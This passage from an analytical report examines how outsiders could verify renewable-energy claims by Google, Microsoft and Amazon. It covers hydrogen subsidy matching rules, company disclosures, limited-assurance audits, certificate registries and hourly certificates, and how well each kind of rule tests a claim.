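Rules for subsidised hydrogen are much stricter. Some supporters of hourly matching mentioned them in the consultation as a sign of growing interest in more detailed matching. The US offers a tax credit of up to $3 per kilogram of clean hydrogen. Producers that want to count grid electricity as clean must retire certificates from new, deliverable plants, and from 2030 they must match them by the hour. The EU sets similar conditions for hydrogen that counts towards its renewable energy targets:

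| Rule | Age of the power plant | Location | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scope 2 Guidance*, 2015 | No limit | Same market | Same year, in practice |
| Proposal of October 2025 | No limit | Same grid area, with exceptions | Same hour for large users |
| RE100 | 15 years, with exceptions | Same market | No hourly rule |
| US hydrogen tax credit | Opened no more than three years before the hydrogen plant, with exceptions | Same grid region | Same year until the end of 2029, then same hour |
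| EU renewable hydrogen | Opened no more than three years before the hydrogen plant, with exceptions | Same price zone, with exceptions | Same month until the end of 2029, then same hour |

The US rules make an exception for existing reactors that might otherwise have closed, accepting up to 200 megawatts from each one that meets certain tests of financial risk. Susquehanna has two reactors, so even if both passed, no more than 400 of Amazon's 1,900 megawatts would count. The rules also accept added output from upgrades, such as new turbines at a dam.

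The EU waives the requirement for new power plants in some places where the grid is very clean. It also gives hydrogen plants that open before 2028 until 2038 to meet the requirement.

These rules show that governments can write all three conditions into law, but nobody has had to comply with the hourly stage yet. Hydrogen producers also have a much stronger reason to accept the cost than data centre companies, which would receive no payment for meeting the same conditions, only a more credible claim. An electrolyser uses about 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so a credit of $3 per kilogram is worth roughly $55 for each megawatt-hour of electricity. That is twice the highest extra cost of hourly matching in the Princeton model of California.

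The American rules may also be tested less than expected, because in 2025 Congress ended the credit for hydrogen plants that start construction after 2027.

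## What an outsider would need to check a claim

A company can truthfully say that it matched all its electricity with renewable energy and still publish too little for anyone else to confirm it. The claim is also ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The company holds certificates for as many megawatt-hours as it used.
2. Clean plants generated that much power in the same hours and on the same grids as the company's use.
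3. The company's purchases caused new clean supply.
4. Emissions are lower as a result.

A purchase can pass one test and fail another. For example, a company can buy power from an old dam that covers every hour of a data centre's use on its own grid, without adding any clean power. A new solar farm on a distant grid that burns mostly coal can lower emissions even though its output doesn't match the data centre's use in time and place.

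### What records can prove

An auditor can verify a company's certificates. Bills and meters show how much electricity the company used, and a registry shows how many certificates it retired, from which plants and for which period. An outsider could repeat the check with a list of the retired certificates. The electricity total is a little uncertain because companies estimate some of it. Amazon, for example, estimates some data centres' electricity use from that of similar ones, according to the schedule Ernst & Young reviewed.

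To check whether a company's clean energy purchases match its electricity use in time and place, an auditor needs the company's hourly use on each grid and the hourly output of the plants it buys from. Meters record both, so the auditor can check the match from measurements once someone has defined the boundaries of each grid area.

An outsider without hourly data can still estimate a data centre's hourly match by assuming constant use. The error is modest because data centres run day and night. For example, the earlier 100 MW data centre with the solar contract has an hourly match of 33% if its use is constant. If it really used 110 MW in the sunny hours and 95 MW in the others, the match would be 37%. With annual totals for each grid and the names of the plants, an outsider could therefore detect a badly exaggerated claim of round-the-clock clean power, but could not tell a 95% match from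 a 98% one.

Records can rule out some claims that a purchase caused new supply, but they cannot prove that it did. For example, a company that signed its contract two years after a wind farm opened did not cause the farm to be built. To check such claims, an outsider needs to know when the developer made its final decision to invest, when the plant opened, when the buyer signed the contract, how long the contract lasts and whether it fixes the price.

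An auditor with access to the developer's files could also look at the other offers for the wind farm's power. If three buyers bid within a dollar of each other, the farm would almost certainly have been built without the winning bidder. If the developer had searched for two years and found no other buyer, there is a strong case that the farm depended on the purchase. But the files would not show whether the new farm discouraged another developer from building, which can only be estimated with a model.

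A claim that emissions are lower also needs a stated baseline. In the solar example, emissions are lower than they would be with the data centre alone, but higher than with neither the data centre nor the solar farm.

An estimate can still be good enough to test a claim. The data centre causes about 960 tonnes of emissions a day, and the solar farm avoids about 480 if it is additional. If each figure could be off by 30%, the data centre would cause at least 672 tonnes and the farm would avoid at most 624. Total emissions would still rise even then, so an outsider could reject a claim that the purchase cancelled out the data centre's emissions. To check this, the outsider needs either the marginal rates the company used and their source, or enough detail about places and hours to apply other rates.

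### What the three companies publish

The table lists the data these tests require and what each company discloses in its latest company-wide environmental data. The companies sometimes announce more about individual deals, such as the 20-year length of Microsoft's contract for the Crane reactor.

| Data | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity by site and hour | Annual totals for four world regions | Annual totals for four world regions and 29 metropolitan areas | No total |
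| Certificates retired, with plant, start date and hour | Only a total for clean power counted | Only a total for clean power counted | No total, but a list of projects |
| Contract date against investment decision | No | No | No |
| Contract length and price structure | No | No | No |
| Share from the ordinary grid mix | 10.6 TWh, or 24% of use | About 2.5 TWh, or 7% of use, by subtraction | No |
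| Both Scope 2 totals by region | Yes | Yes | World totals only |
| Marginal rates used, with their source | No | No | No |

Microsoft's table of electricity use by metropolitan area, the first it has published, comes closest to site-level data. It covers 29 areas, including Querétaro in Mexico, with only 6,362 MWh, but leaves out leased data centres. It also doesn't show clean power by area, so a reader cannot tell whether Microsoft's purchases match its use in any of them.

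The schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed for Alphabet gives water use for 40 named data centre locations but electricity use for none of them. It also leaves out any clean power bought beyond the company's electricity use. Alphabet counts 33.0 TWh from power purchase agreements and other contracts, which a footnote describes as the portion "necessary to maintain the 100% renewable electricity match". With on-site generation and the grid share, the total is 43,586,600 MWh, exactly the company's electricity use. Google may have bought more, and the size of any surplus matters for judging its hourly score, as the Princeton model showed.

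A list of retired certificates by plant would help more than any other missing data, because outsiders could then find much of the rest themselves. In the US, for example, the government's Energy Information Administration publishes the opening date and output of most power plants, and press releases often give contract dates.

A list would also show how much of Amazon's 100% comes from certificates that fill gaps. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) puts the time from contract to operation at two to three years and allows Amazon to buy extra certificates "in line with the expected generation of the projects we have contracted". Amazon also buys unbundled certificates when its projects generate less than it forecast, according to a footnote in the schedule behind its 100% claim. Amazon gives no volume for either kind of purchase.

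### What the auditors checked

Accounting firms reviewed figures from all three companies, but only to the level of "limited assurance". In a full examination, an accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects. In a limited review, the accountant does much less work and concludes only that it knows of no material changes the figures need. For Alphabet, Ernst & Young mainly questioned staff and checked whether figures looked plausible beside one another ("analytical procedures"). For Microsoft, Deloitte also checked some of the arithmetic, compared some figures with the underlying records or watched how staff collected the data.

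The accountants check the figures against stated criteria, but the companies write the criteria for the renewable percentages themselves. Alphabet's formula doesn't account for where the clean power was generated, so Ernst & Young could accept the company's 100% figure despite the shortfall in Asia-Pacific. No company's criteria include a purchase's effect on the grid, so none of the reviews tested it.

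Ernst & Young reviewed Amazon's renewable energy percentage. The published statement gives the formula and the result, 100%, but not the renewable megawatt-hours or electricity use a reader would need to repeat the calculation.

Deloitte's review of Microsoft did not cover earlier years, the electricity totals by region or the list of metropolitan areas. An outsider who wants to compare Microsoft's purchases with its electricity use in particular places therefore has to rely on figures that Deloitte did not review.

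A review also doesn't correct weaknesses that the criteria allow. Alphabet says in its notes that nobody publishes residual rates outside Europe that account for voluntary purchases, and that this "may result in double counting between electricity consumers". This probably has little effect on Google's reported emissions in North America. If the residual rate there is about 9% above the grid average, as the rough calculation from NREL's estimate suggests for the US, using it would raise the market-based total by only about 0.07 Mt.

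The effect on the 100% claim could be larger. Outside Europe, Alphabet takes the renewable share of each grid from international energy statistics, which do not subtract the power that other buyers have claimed. Google counts 10.6 TWh of renewable power from ordinary grids. If other buyers had already claimed a third of that, 3.5 TWh would be counted twice, equal to 8% of Google's electricity use.

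A full examination would make the certificate and electricity data more reliable, but it would do little to test whether a purchase caused new supply.

### How registries prevent double use

The system for tracking certificates works better. When an owner retires a certificate, a registry locks it. The US has nine main tracking systems, and Texas launched the first in 2001. EPA (2025) concludes that they have prevented certificates from being issued or claimed twice.

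Adding hourly certificates to this system creates a new risk. Suppose a wind farm generates 1,000 MWh in June, including 3 MWh between 2 and 3 a.m. on the 10th. If the registry issues 1,000 ordinary certificates and another organisation issues hourly certificates for the same power, the owner could sell those 3 MWh twice. EnergyTag, a non-profit organisation, publishes a voluntary standard to prevent this. EnergyTag's *Granular Certificates Guide* describes three arrangements:

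- The existing registry starts issuing hourly certificates itself.
- An approved outside organisation issues them under the registry's rules and oversight.
- An outside organisation issues them without the registry's involvement, but only for ordinary certificates that someone has already cancelled. It cancels each hourly certificate as it issues it, in the name of the same buyer, so nobody can sell it on.

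The standard also defines separate roles for issuing certificates, matching them with a customer's use and verifying the match against meter readings.

In Europe, a group of registries and grid companies is using outside issuers, overseen by the registries, to issue hourly certificates, because national registries could not issue them without a change in EU law. Energy Track and Trace's *Energy Tracking from Source to Switch with Granular Certificates* explains that a plant must also belong to the guarantee-of-origin system, and that a claim becomes official only when the buyer cancels the guarantees.

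In the US, Xpansiv, which runs certificate registries, lets users opt in to hourly certificates in a system that tracks nearly 100 gigawatts of renewable plants. CleanCounts (2025), the registry formerly called M-RETS, announced plans to apply the EnergyTag standard to plants in the grid region that covers much of the Midwest.

Batteries are harder to track. *Google-backed pilot demonstrates hourly carbon accounting for US BESS using granular certificates* (Bonner, 2026) describes a three-month trial with two large American batteries. Google contracted for them to charge at midday and discharge in the evening, using solar certificates it already owned. Quintrace, which supplied the software, checked each hour against the EnergyTag standard and allowed for energy lost in the batteries. LevelTen, which advises companies on buying clean power, managed the registry accounts to prevent double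 counting. The batteries charged and discharged a total of 9.2 gigawatt-hours, less than Google uses worldwide in two hours.

The trial is good evidence that a registry can track clean power through a battery, but much weaker evidence that Google's money changed what happened on the grid. Batteries earn money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. On a grid with plenty of solar power, that often means charging at midday and discharging in the evening. The operators kept control of the batteries and could still respond to prices, so they might have followed much the same schedule without Google.

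EnergyTag (2026) wrote in a letter to California regulators that its standard also covers claims of deliverability and "incrementality", a term that usually refers to new supply. A verifier can check whether a plant meets a rule, such as a maximum age, but meeting the rule does not show additionality.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these data private. If Microsoft published the price it pays for wind power, wind developers would know how much it is willing to pay. Rivals could use hourly electricity data to estimate how fast a lab is filling a new data centre or when it started a large training run.

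Outsiders can often check a claim without the most sensitive contract details. To judge whether a contract helped a developer borrow, an outsider needs to know that it fixed the price for 15 years, but not whether that price was $40 or $50 per MWh. It is also hard to justify keeping plant names secret, since companies already announce many of their projects and Amazon promotes its portfolio.

Publishing hourly electricity use after a delay would address much of the concern about disclosing it. A rival would learn little in 2028 from a data centre's consumption in 2026, but an outsider could still use the figures to check the company's claim for 2026. But the company would get two years of publicity from the claim before anyone could show it was wrong.

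Security is a stronger reason to withhold hourly data for a single building, because an attacker might use them to find when an outage would do the most damage. A company could instead publish the combined hourly use of all its sites in a grid area. That would hide each building's pattern and still let outsiders test hourly matching, which is done by grid area. Annual totals reveal much less, and Microsoft's list for 29 areas suggests that large companies can publish them safely.

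Where a company has only one site in an area, a registry or auditor could hold the hourly data and publish only the resulting match. Outsiders would have to trust that calculation, so the third party should publish its method. It should also cover every area where the company operates, so that the company cannot show only its best results. Companies can also obscure too much by combining figures. Alphabet, for confidentiality, merges its emissions from capital goods with those from the use of its products, so a reader cannot see exactly how much its construction and server purchases emit.

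Hourly data is a bigger burden for small companies. S&P Global reports that many lack the capacity to process it, and that market participants have to use several platforms with separate logins and sometimes reconcile records by hand. These are good reasons to exempt small users and adopt common data formats.

The work involved in hourly reporting is a poor argument for exempting the largest AI companies. A company with 200 sites would have about 1.75 million hourly readings a year, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Google already calculates an hourly score for its data centres, so most of the extra work would be preparing the data for publication and having someone check them.

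### How well each kind of rule tests a claim

The current annual rules let an auditor confirm that a company holds enough certificates. An hourly rule with a deliverability requirement would also let the auditor check whether the clean power matched the company's electricity use in time and place, but not whether any particular purchase caused new supply.

A rule that clean power must come from new plants, like the one in the hydrogen rules, comes closer to showing that a company's purchases cut emissions, but the company's accounts would still not include an estimate of the tonnes avoided. A consequential report would include that estimate, but it would not show whether the company's clean power matched its electricity use.

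A company would therefore have to publish both an hourly account and a consequential report to address all four meanings of its claim. In the table, "verifiable" means an auditor could confirm the statement from certificates, contracts and meter readings.

| Kind of rule | The company holds certificates for its use | Clean supply matched its use in time and place | Its purchases caused new supply | Emissions are lower as a result |
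|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual market-based | Verifiable | Only to the same year and broad market | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hourly with deliverability | Verifiable | Verifiable, unless the company uses estimated hourly profiles | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hourly with new supply | Verifiable | Verifiable, unless the company uses estimated hourly profiles | Plant's age verifiable, but not whether it depended on the buyer | No estimate, though most models find a cut |
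| Consequential report | Not tested | Not tested | Estimated, if the report includes a test of additionality | Estimated, with a result that depends on the marginal rates |
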